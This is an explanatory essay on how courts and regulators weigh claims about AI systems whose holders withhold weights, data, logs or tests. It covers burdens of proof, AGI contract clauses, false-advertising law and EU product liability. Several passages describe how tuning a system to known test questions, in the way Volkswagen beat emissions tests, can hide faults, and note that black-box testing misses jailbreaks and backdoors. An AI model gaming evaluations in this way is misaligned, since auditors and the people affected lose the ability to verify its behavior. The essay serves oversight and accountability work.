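# How courts and regulators should assess unverifiable claims about undisclosed AI systems

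## Why claims about hidden AI systems are hard to check

An undisclosed AI system is one whose holder keeps its weights, code, training data or internal test results from the people who must judge a claim about it. Judges, regulators and patent examiners may face such claims when, for example, a company advertises a product, a patient sues an insurer that relied on an algorithm, or a supplier offers police a program that ties suspects to crime scenes. The asserting party is whoever makes the claim, and the holder is whoever controls the system and the records about it. They are often the same company, but a hospital or employer that bought a tool may know little more about it than the person suing. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that challengers are worse off when the tool was bought from another company,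 because the law gives a developer who is not a party to the lawsuit stronger protection against compelled access.

### Three kinds of claim

A capability claim is a statement that a system can or cannot perform a task at a stated level. The maker of a DNA program makes one when it tells a court that the program can reliably link a suspect to a mixed sample. An autonomy claim is a statement about how much a system relies on human help. The shopping app Nate advertised purchases made by AI, but US prosecutors allege that contractors completed them by hand. A sentience claim is a statement that a system has or lacks feelings or conscious experience. The seller of a companion chatbot makes one by telling a customer that the bot misses him.

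Claims about a hidden system's capability, autonomy and sentience need different evidence. Tests against known answers provide evidence about capability but little about autonomy, since a completed purchase looks the same whether a program or a contractor typed in the address. The useful evidence for autonomy is payroll records, logs and staff testimony. There is no agreed test for sentience.

Claims that a system cannot do something are also harder to check than claims that it can. One honest demonstration shows that a system can do a thing at least once, though not how often. Failed attempts do not prove that it can't. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that there are so many possible inputs that outsiders must guess which ones to try, and that such testing has proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a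 model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior). When a developer says that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the claim rests on the attempts that testers made.

Companies tend to describe their systems as more or less autonomous depending on the audience. Customers and investors pay for automation, so sellers have reason to play down the work of human staff, while defendants have reason to emphasize it. Patients' families have sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a model used in decisions about care after a hospital stay. The company says that the model only guided physicians. State Farm, accused of treating Black homeowners' insurance claims with more suspicion, admitted to using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools but said that employees decided each claim individually. As Cen and colleagues explain, this argument can make it harder for plaintiffs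 to sue as a class, because they must point to a common policy rather than many separate human judgments.

### What the holder can keep back

The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until a model performs well. The code includes the programs that trained the model and the programs that run it. Training data is the text, images or records used to train the model, and developers guard it closely. Meta said that the "data mixes" for its Llama 2 model "are intentionally withheld for competitive reasons"; authors suing Meta over copyright replied that it withheld them to avoid scrutiny.

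The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of every user's message, is less obvious. Users normally don't see it, and a company can change a product's behavior in minutes by editing it, without new training. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X. Official accounts blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other.

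Logs record what went into a system, what came out and sometimes what staff did next. They matter most for questions about what happened on a particular day, and they are easily lost. Every day, Canadian immigration authorities deleted the spreadsheets in which a program called Chinook showed visa officers applicants' details, so the applicant in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024) could not see how the software had presented her case. Internal test results may include failures that the marketing material leaves out. A holder can also hide the role of workers who correct the system's output or do the job it supposedly does.

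Even with all this material, a challenger would be short of the expertise, computing power and software tools needed to use it. Cen and colleagues count these among the main inequalities in AI litigation.

Companies that refuse to disclose their systems usually claim trade secrecy, which protects commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrecy as the default protection for algorithms and source code, in part because copyright and patent law suit them badly. It also notes that nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, and examination might end the secrecy, so most companies just assert the right. When the code of one supposedly proprietary breathalyzer was disclosed, it consisted mainly of general algorithms that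 arguably would not have qualified.

Cen and colleagues found a similar problem in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side demands evidence from the other. The challenger must show why access is necessary, and often cannot show it without access. They surveyed 24 proceedings involving disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

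Courts can handle secret material with a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye et al., 2025), which the Federal Judicial Center distributes to US federal judges. Baker and Hobart note that the federal rules already allow a judge to order that a trade secret "be revealed only in a specified way," and they are openly skeptical of litigants who say they cannot show an algorithm even to the court. Their skepticism seems right, since secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees an algorithm but a poor reason to withhold it from everyone.

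### Why the code alone would not settle it

With conventional software, reading the code can decide a case. The best example is FST, a DNA program that uses the same general method as TrueAllele. After a federal court ordered disclosure of its code, an audit found a rule that left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA data. The published method did not reveal this rule, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The audit could find it because a programmer had written it explicitly into the code.

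Most current AI systems are built on neural networks, whose rules nobody writes down. The training code specifies how to adjust a network's weights, and the resulting rules depend on the data and the adjustment process. Cen and colleagues stress that nearly identical procedures can produce different systems, so a harmless description of the training is compatible with a harmful result. The weights are also hard to interpret. Baker and Hobart imagine a program that predicts whether a defendant will return to prison. The judge and lawyers might not know how much, if at all, it relies on race, past convictions or the letter "S" in the defendant's name. Researchers have methods for studying a network's internal computations, and these are improving, but they involve experiments on a running model, so reading a printout of the weights would not be enough.

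Running the model brings its own difficulty, because the same input can produce different outputs. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score *z* for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, *T*, sets how random the draw is. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the answer should never vary.

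An AI model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City," and the answers diverged further after that. The differences arose because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. A server that handles many users' requests together changes that order with the size of the batch, so one person's answer depends a little on how busy the server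 was. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers matched, but the fix slowed the system down. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

A court should therefore not treat an innocent answer on a rerun as proof that the harmful answer never appeared. It should also recognize that a holder who says exact repetition is impossible may only mean that its usual setup does not allow it. Differences between runs can also go beyond wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, found that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the chips, could produce significantly different responses and ultimately affect accuracy, especially in models that reason at length before answering. A test score can therefore depend on the setup as well as the model.

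Cen and colleagues warn that a developer may update or retire the model behind a disputed output before anyone examines it. It is hard to know how often models change without notice, but Chauvin and colleagues provide some early evidence. For more than four months they sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model to customers) and tracked the probabilities returned for the first token of the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the researchers had no confirmed list of changes to check against, so 37 is a count of unexplained shifts. But 34 of them affected models whose weights anyone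 can download, so even when weights are published, a customer cannot tell from them what is running on the provider's server.

Baker and Hobart conclude that a court may need to ask how a system performed at the time in dispute, as well as in testing. A good result from this year's version is weak evidence of how last year's version performed.

### Levels of access

Black-box access lets someone only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets them examine its weights and internal computations. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for arrangements in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each word. They use "outside-the-box" for access to material about the system, such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

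| Access | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets; try by hand, or with automated search, to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | All of the above, plus searches that the model's output probabilities guide |
| White-box | All of the above, plus much stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, and further training to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Check the data and methods, see what the developer already found, design better-aimed tests |

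Specialists disagree about how much black-box access, the lowest level, can establish. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum an auditor needs, since it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough. Test results depend on which questions the tester thought to ask, and a developer who knows the questions can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The two positions are compatible. Black-box testing may be enough to support a modest positive claim, provided that the system tested is the one in dispute, but a broad negative claim requires more evidence than such testing can provide.

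Sources define "white-box access" differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts source code and the training procedure as part of it, while Casper and colleagues exclude source code. It is safer for an order to list the items it covers, because the term alone could lead to a second dispute.

### Who decides, and how sure they must be

| Institution | What it must decide |
|---|---|
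| Civil court | Whether one party owes another money or some other remedy |
| Criminal court | Whether the prosecution has proved guilt |
| Consumer regulator, such as the US Federal Trade Commission | Whether a seller misled buyers or lacked evidence for what it said |
| Securities regulator, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission | Whether a company misled investors on a point that mattered to them |
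| Patent office | Whether an invention qualifies for a patent, including whether the application teaches a skilled person to make and use it (enablement) |
| AI regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office | Whether a developer has met its duties under an AI statute |

The same brochure claim could come before most of these bodies and be judged differently by each. A patent examiner mostly judges a document and may never see the system run. A consumer regulator may not need to find out whether the product works if the seller had no evidence when it made the claim. In court, a judge may first have to decide whether a jury should hear an expert's evidence about the system. US federal judges decide this using the test from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision.

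Much then depends on the burden of proof, which is the duty to produce evidence on a point and persuade the decision-maker of it. The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must persuade, and US law has three main standards. Most civil cases use preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The US Courts' glossary, as reproduced in Public.Law's *standard of proof* entry, defines this as "50 percent plus," and Australian and English courts call it the balance of probabilities. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard that requires the decision-maker to find the contention highly probable, according to the legal publisher Nolo, citing the Supreme Court. Beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal guilt, is the highest.

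The middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, is an exception in civil litigation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a standard above preponderance applies only where a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in certain rare cases. He did not list technical difficulty as a reason for a higher standard, so a civil litigant with a claim about a hidden AI system normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than false.

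Suppose logs and tests leave a judge about 70 percent confident that a product worked without human help. The party who had to prove autonomy would win an ordinary civil case, but would lose if the standard were clear and convincing evidence or proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge's confidence in the claim is separate from the system's accuracy, since a judge can be nearly certain that a tool is wrong one time in five.

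### The order of the work

The assessment starts with the wording of the claim, because "our AI handles claims" cannot be true or false until someone says which version, which claims and how much human help. The next step is to establish who must prove the claim and what follows if the system's holder refuses to open its files. Collecting records comes before experiments, since logs can be deleted and models retired during the dispute. Gaps in the records determine how much access to request and under what protection, and then which tests to run from outside, or whether the holder can prove the point by technical means without revealing the system. Only after these steps is there expert evidence worth judging. Developers' safety statements, patent applications and sentience claims each require some changes to this process. The last step is to weigh all the evidence and word a finding that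 goes no further than it supports.

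## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Suppose a software company tells insurers, "Our AI handles claims with 95 percent accuracy, better than people." An insurer buys the program, is unhappy with it and sues. No expert could say whether the company's statement is true, because almost any test result would fit some reading of it. The judge should make the parties specify seven things about the statement before anyone runs a test.

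| Part | What to fix | The company's way out if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The exact version, with its settings and system prompt | "You tested the old one" |
| Task | Which insurance claims, and what counts as handling one | "Handling" only meant sorting claims into folders |
| Conditions | What the inputs look like and where they come from | The photographs were blurry, or the forms were in Spanish |
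| Measure and threshold | Which errors count, who decides what the right answer was, and how many errors are too many | The company picks the most flattering statistic once the results are in |
| Human help | Who may step in, and when | Staff correct the mistakes and the program gets the credit |
| Date | The period for which the claim is supposed to hold | It was true at launch, or will be after the next update |
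| Comparison | Whom or what the system must beat | "People" turn out to be trainees in their first week |

With all seven in place, the claim might read:

> Between January 1 and March 31, 2026, version 3.2 of the program, with the insurer's settings, decided every windshield claim under $1,000 that customers filed in English with a photograph. No employee changed a decision before it reached the customer. The program refused at most 2 percent of the claims that a panel of senior adjusters would have paid, and paid at most 10 percent of those the panel would have refused. The insurer's own adjusters, working from the same files, made more errors of both kinds.

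It makes a poor advertisement, but an expert with the files could show that it is false.

The single accuracy figure had to go. If 95 of every 100 windshield claims deserve payment, a program that pays everybody is 95 percent accurate and useless. Under the new wording that program fails, since it pays every claim that the panel would have refused. (How many files the panel must read to measure such rates is a matter for the design of the test.)

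Human help can distort the figures just as badly. A program might receive 1,000 claims, pass the 400 hardest to staff and get 570 of the other 600 right. Its maker can then advertise 95 percent accuracy, although the program correctly decided only 57 percent of the claims it received. The success rates claimed for the shopping app Nate raise the same question of who did the work.

A claim that a system cannot do something needs the same seven parts, but the conditions must include the testers' effort. For example, "Our model cannot help anyone build a weapon" becomes a statement that testers with a specified skill level, number of hours and level of access failed to get a specified kind of help from a particular version.

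Because the insurer relied on the advertisement, the judge should restate the claim as a reasonable buyer would have understood it, without improving it into something the company never said. Vague wording doesn't necessarily protect the seller. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a seller whose words reasonably carry two meanings, one of them false, is liable for the false one.

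### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft's multibillion-dollar partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, depended on a claim that lacked most of these parts. Microsoft first invested in 2019 and received rights to OpenAI's technology, but only up to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match or surpass people at most kinds of work.

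OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the companies' 2019 contract, which became a trial exhibit, used nearly the same words. "Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much human help is allowed. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, so a system that excelled at desk work but couldn't lift a box might meet the definition by one of these measures but not another.

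OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. In a 2019 announcement, it expected AGI to master more fields than any one person could, each "to the world-expert level." In an April court filing, OpenAI (2025) called it "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans," which, taken literally, includes a chess program.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had fallen out with OpenAI, alleged in his *Complaint* (2024) that a board friendly to Microsoft would put off the declaration forever. Both fears were reasonable, because nobody could use the definition of AGI to show that the board was wrong.

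In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed to tie AGI to systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes The Information's December 2024 report of this agreement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The definition is hard to test because, although accountants can count profits, the *ability* to generate them is a forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of what a system can do. It depends on prices, costs and competitors, so a system could earn a lot of money even if a far more capable one lost money. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

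In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the test they would apply. An independent panel removes the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant.

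The companies also made less depend on the panel's answer. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI first. But OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights still depended on AGI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had that same year called AGI "not a super useful term," and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, had described claiming such a milestone for oneself as "nonsensical benchmark hacking."

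On April 27, 2026 the companies replaced the remaining triggers with dates. OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) states that Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI keeps paying a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison reads that phrase as the end of the clause, and the phrase is hard to read any other way.

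After the change, Microsoft no longer risks losing its revenue share because of a declaration it cannot check. OpenAI can plan around a capped bill and never has to open its models to a panel in order to stop paying. Neither company has a financial reason to argue about how capable a model is. But the payments no longer depend on the technology, so even if everyone agreed that OpenAI had built AGI in 2027, it would still owe Microsoft a share until 2030 or until it reached the cap.

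People who draft contracts, settlements and consent orders can often make the same trade if the hidden fact only marks when an obligation should end. A court usually can't, because the dispute is about the hidden fact itself, such as whether an algorithm cut off a patient's care.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit, filed in a California state court in February 2024, could have forced a judge to decide what counts as AGI. Musk alleged that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful released model, "is an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside Microsoft's license. He asked the court to rule that both GPT-4 and Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project known from press reports, were AGI. He acknowledged in the complaint that it "is not clear what Q* is."

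His evidence on GPT-4 was its exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and a paper in which Microsoft researchers wrote that it could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. This evidence has some force under the complaint's own description of AGI, a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human." It falls well short of the contract's definition, because passing exams is not outperforming people at most paid work, and the researchers themselves called GPT-4 incomplete. According to the complaint, OpenAI's board decides whether OpenAI has attained AGI for the purposes of the license. A judge would have had to choose a definition, and then decide whether a court's view of GPT-4 could replace the board's, before any evidence about the model mattered.

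No judge ruled on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A later complaint, reposted by HackerNoon, repeated the claim that it had, but the trial in a federal court in Oakland addressed other questions. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the main ones as whether Musk's dealings with the founders had created a charitable trust and whether the founders had breached it. Even a verdict on those questions might not have required a finding on AGI.

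On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk came before a cut-off date for each count, and The American Bazaar gives the dates as August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022 and November 14, 2021. The jury answered only the timing questions on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal.

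The law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that a verdict that a suit came too late concerns when a complaint can be heard, not whether it was right. They expect the appeal to stay on that narrow ground too. This is still a respectable way for a court to decide a case involving an untestable claim about an AI system. Whether someone sued in time is an ordinary question of fact that a jury can answer without examining a model. A judge should look for a ground like this before ordering months of testing, while accepting that the question about the system stays open and may come back in another lawsuit.

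### When a slogan is a statement of fact

A seller accused of false advertising may argue that the claim was puffery, the US legal term for boasting so exaggerated, or praise so vague, that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. Sellers are not liable for puffery, but they are liable for false statements of fact, which are specific enough for evidence to prove or disprove.

In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute over grass seed, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Less is More" was puffery, but that competitors could sue over "50% Less Mowing" because it was specific and measurable. Context can also turn puffery into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), another appeals court treated "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." as puffery on its own, but as a misleading statement of fact once Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing the two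 chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

An invented slogan such as "The world's smartest AI" is almost certainly puffery, since there is no agreed scale of smartness. But if a company prints it above a chart of test scores, buyers may reasonably take it as a claim to have the highest scores, and the company should have to defend the chart.

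The slogan "Shops for you with no human involved" is a statement of fact because it describes an absolute characteristic of the product, and a single payroll record showing that people were paid to do the shopping could disprove it.

"Reviews contracts like a senior lawyer" is harder to test. The company will call it a figure of speech, but a small business might well stop using its lawyer because of it, which suggests that buyers take it as a promise about quality. The FTC took a similar view in 2024, when it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its product performed at a human lawyer's level. A decision-maker who treats the slogan as a factual claim still has to work out the missing parts, above all what kind of contract it covers and how many clauses a senior lawyer would be allowed to miss.

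Someone sued over a boast can defend it as puffery, but that defense doesn't help a party who needs a court to believe the boast. If a police supplier tells a court that its program is "highly accurate," the judge can give the phrase no weight until the supplier restates it with all seven parts. A company that advertises that it has "reached AGI" may be puffing, but when two parties write "AGI" into a contract and make money depend on it, a court will normally try to give the term a meaning.

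### Gaming the threshold

The main objection to precise wording is that it gives the party making the claim an exact target. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the official laboratory test and fully controlled emissions only during the test. AI developers can do something similar with less effort if they know the test questions. The insurance company's supplier could train its program on windshield claims until it met both limits, but leave it very bad at handling storm damage.

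This is a real drawback, but vague wording is easier to game because the party making the claim doesn't need to change the system. It can wait for the results and then choose the meaning that fits them, as either Microsoft or Musk could have accused OpenAI's board of doing. Cheating on a precise claim at least takes work and can leave evidence. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, and regulators did not need a vaguer limit to act on the findings.

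The claim should be public and the test cases secret. In the insurance example, the expert could draw the files after the company has finalized version 3.2, using insurance claims the company has never seen. It also helps to limit both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, because a program could otherwise reduce wrongful refusals by paying nearly everyone.

A company may also release version 3.3 the day after it loses a case about version 3.2. The finding should still cover only version 3.2, because the evidence was about that version. But a regulator's order about future conduct can forbid the company from making the same claim about any later version until it has evidence for that version.

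## Deciding who must prove the claim, and what a refusal to disclose means

The software company now claims that version 3.2 decided windshield claims on its own and made fewer errors than the insurer's adjusters, which is precise enough to prove or disprove. Suppose the company refuses to hand over its logs, and tests from outside are inconclusive. If the insurer has sued for false advertising in a US court, the company will probably win, because the insurer had to prove the claim false and couldn't. The company will probably lose if the FTC has brought the case, because it cannot show what basis it had for the claim it advertised.

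The burden of proof has two parts, producing evidence and persuading the decision-maker, and they may fall on different sides. The table shows how each part works when the holder of the system stays silent.

| Forum | Who must prove what | Standard of proof | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, when it alleges that an advertiser lacked evidence | The advertiser must produce the evidence it relied on; the FTC must show that this was inadequate | Preponderance | The advertiser has nothing to rely on and usually loses |
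| SEC, when it checks an investment adviser's marketing | The adviser must back up its factual statements on demand; the SEC must prove a violation | Preponderance | The SEC presumes that the adviser had no reasonable basis |
| US civil court, when a competitor or customer sues | The plaintiff must usually prove the statement false or misleading | Preponderance | Little, unless the holder disobeys a court order or destroys evidence on purpose |
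| EU national court, when a product has injured someone | The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them | Set by national law | The court presumes a defect, and the maker may rebut this |
| US criminal court | The prosecution must prove guilt | Beyond a reasonable doubt | The accused's silence doesn't count; a silent prosecution may lose its evidence or its case |

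### Evidence before the advertisement

The FTC announced its substantiation rule in a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertising claim that Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment, numbed the skin. The agency dismissed the complaint but kept the rule. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review comment on the decision, an advertiser who lacked a reasonable basis for a claim broke the law "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true." The FTC reasoned that buyers should not have to take an "economic gamble" to find out whether a product works, according to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021).

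The FTC (1984) later explained the reasoning in a policy statement. An objective claim about a product implies that the seller has good grounds for it. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none, so a seller without grounds deceives them even if the product works.

This rule suits undisclosed systems well because the FTC can win without inspecting the system, by examining only what the seller knew on the day the advertisement ran. The duty also covers advertising agencies, which rarely see the inner workings of the products they advertise. A company that resells another developer's model can't use the developer's secrecy as an excuse, because it could have tested the product or made a smaller claim.

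The amount of evidence a seller needs depends first on what the advertisement says. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. If the advertisement implies no particular level of support, the FTC weighs the Pfizer factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

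If an app falsely promises playlists "you'll enjoy more," the result is a dull evening, and a survey of users might be enough to support the claim. A false claim that a program finds pneumonia on chest X-rays as reliably as a radiologist could delay treatment. Specialists would expect its maker to at least test it on old images with confirmed diagnoses, which is far cheaper than a drug trial. Weighing benefits and costs can also favor the seller, because if the FTC demanded a clinical trial for every modest claim, buyers would never hear about some useful products.

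AI developers will usually find it hard to argue that evidence costs too much, because they already have the system and often the logs of its past work. A harder problem is that the evidence becomes outdated. *AI Washing* (2026), a guide for investors from the law firm Debevoise, recommends checking claims again whenever the product changes.

In court, each side bears part of the burden of proof. In *FTC v. QT* (2006), a case about an "ionized" bracelet sold for pain relief, a federal district court in Chicago held that the sellers had to establish what evidence they had relied on, and that the FTC then had to show it was inadequate. A seller who refuses to produce anything fails at the first step.

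The FTC may consider evidence gathered after an advertisement runs when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was good enough, and how broad an order to impose. Later evidence cannot replace evidence that the seller never had. If the software company first tests version 3.2 after the FTC's letter arrives, excellent results may persuade the agency to drop the matter or narrow its order, but they don't erase the violation. The agency's procedural rules also allow it to exclude evidence that a company failed to produce under subpoena, which stops the company from withholding its records during the investigation and then using the best of them at trial.

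Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for withholding substantiation from the FTC. The agency asks for it through nonpublic letters or, if necessary, formal demands, and rarely publicizes such an investigation before it ends.

Similarly, Article 12 of the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices requires member states to let courts or authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat those claims as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. In the UK, the advertising industry's code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The British and American rules concern the evidence a seller had when it made the claim, while the EU provision concerns the evidence a trader can produce when asked.

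### Investment advisers

Investment advisers, the firms that manage money or recommend investments for clients, face a stricter rule. Under the SEC's Marketing Rule, adopted in December 2020, an adviser may not advertise a material statement of fact unless it has a "reasonable basis for believing it will be able to substantiate" the statement when the SEC asks. This covers a claim like "Our AI selects every stock in the fund," but probably not "We believe AI will change investing," which is an opinion.

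The important word in the SEC's marketing rule for investment advisers is "demand." In InvestmentNews' *Marketing rule 'represents balance' in mandate to back up claims*, Mark Perlow, a partner at the law firm Dechert, says that advisers always needed a reasonable basis for their claims, but SEC staff can now ask for all the support at once and presume a violation if it isn't there. An SEC official quoted in the same article denies that firms must keep "a bible or book" of every claim they have ever made. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension*, a notice about the rule's paperwork, suggests that firms make a record when the advertisement appears or adopt policies that ensure the support exists.

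For an AI claim, that record might name the model version, state which decisions the model made and which staff made, and include a sample of logs. An employee could compile it in an afternoon. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2024) reports that SEC examiners have already found simpler failures, such as advisers who advertised themselves as "free of all conflicts" when they had conflicts, and others who misstated their employees' education.

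The rule covers only advisers' marketing, so it doesn't apply to a robot manufacturer that exaggerates its AI to shareholders. The SEC must normally show that such a company misled investors on a material point, and a lack of supporting records is only part of that proof.

### The private plaintiff's harder position

Private parties can't sue under the FTC Act. A competitor can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, and a customer can sue under state consumer law. In both kinds of case, many courts require the plaintiff to prove that the claim is false.

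In *Sandoz v. Richardson-Vicks* (1990), a rival challenged advertisements saying that a children's cough syrup started working at once. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the rival had to show that the claim was false or misleading, not just that the advertiser's evidence was inadequate. A California appeals court took the same view in *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a case about homeopathic remedies. California law lets public prosecutors demand an advertiser's evidence, but the court refused to give private plaintiffs the same power because anyone could then force a company to defend every sentence of its advertising, which the legislature had wanted to avoid.

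That worry is reasonable for cough syrup, which a rival can buy and test in a trial, but weaker for an undisclosed system. An insurer who suspects that the software company's staff quietly correct the program's decisions can't confirm this by buying the program.

A plaintiff can sometimes get around the rule by attacking a claim about evidence instead of a claim about the product. When an advertisement states that "tests prove" something, the plaintiff can show that the tests don't prove it. The federal appeals court in New York accepted this approach in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a case about motor oil. So "independent testing shows 95 percent accuracy" is easier to challenge than "95 percent accurate." The Philadelphia court also softened its position in *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), which concerned an antacid sold as "Night Time Strength." It held that a court may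 treat a completely unsubstantiated claim as false without further evidence from the plaintiff. This helps against a company that has no support for its claim, but the plaintiff has to find that out first.

It also helps to challenge the plainest factual statement. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) notes that a court can presume a literally false claim, such as "AI-powered" on a product with no AI in it, deceived people. For vaguer words like "smart," a competitor typically needs consumer surveys or expert evidence about what buyers understood.

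A cheaper option for competitors is the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews national advertising and expects advertisers to support their claims. Its decisions are only recommendations, but it can refer companies that ignore it to the FTC.

How active the FTC is therefore matters, and law firms disagree about it. Debevoise wrote in May 2026 that federal regulators had become less active under the current administration. Troutman Pepper Locke, writing in August, counted 13 FTC actions over AI washing and argued that enforcement had continued, perhaps even intensified. If Debevoise is right, the FTC has the easiest rule for challenging a claim about a hidden system but isn't using it much.

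### Presumed defects in the European Union

EU law gives an injured person more help. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. Under Article 10, as reproduced by the legal website Lexaris, the claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But Articles 9 and 10 change what happens when she can't see the evidence.

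Suppose a woman with diabetes is hospitalized after following an app's advice on insulin doses. Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her dose history and medical records might do that. The court must then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge must consider trade secrets and can protect them. The judge can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, so unlabeled logs may not be enough. Plausibility is a much easier test than challengers have faced in American disputes over source code.

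If the maker doesn't disclose, the court presumes that the app was defective. The woman's claim also requires that the defect caused her injury, but the court presumes that too if the injury is typical of such a defect, as a dangerous drop in blood sugar is typical of an excessive dose. The maker may rebut both presumptions, but to do so it will often need the test results and logs that it refused to hand over.

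Disclosure may not help her much, because an expert can have the weights and still not know why the app recommended that dose. Article 10(4) therefore requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, in particular because of technical complexity, and shows that whatever is to be presumed is likely. Under the directive's preamble, she need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics or why they make proof hard.

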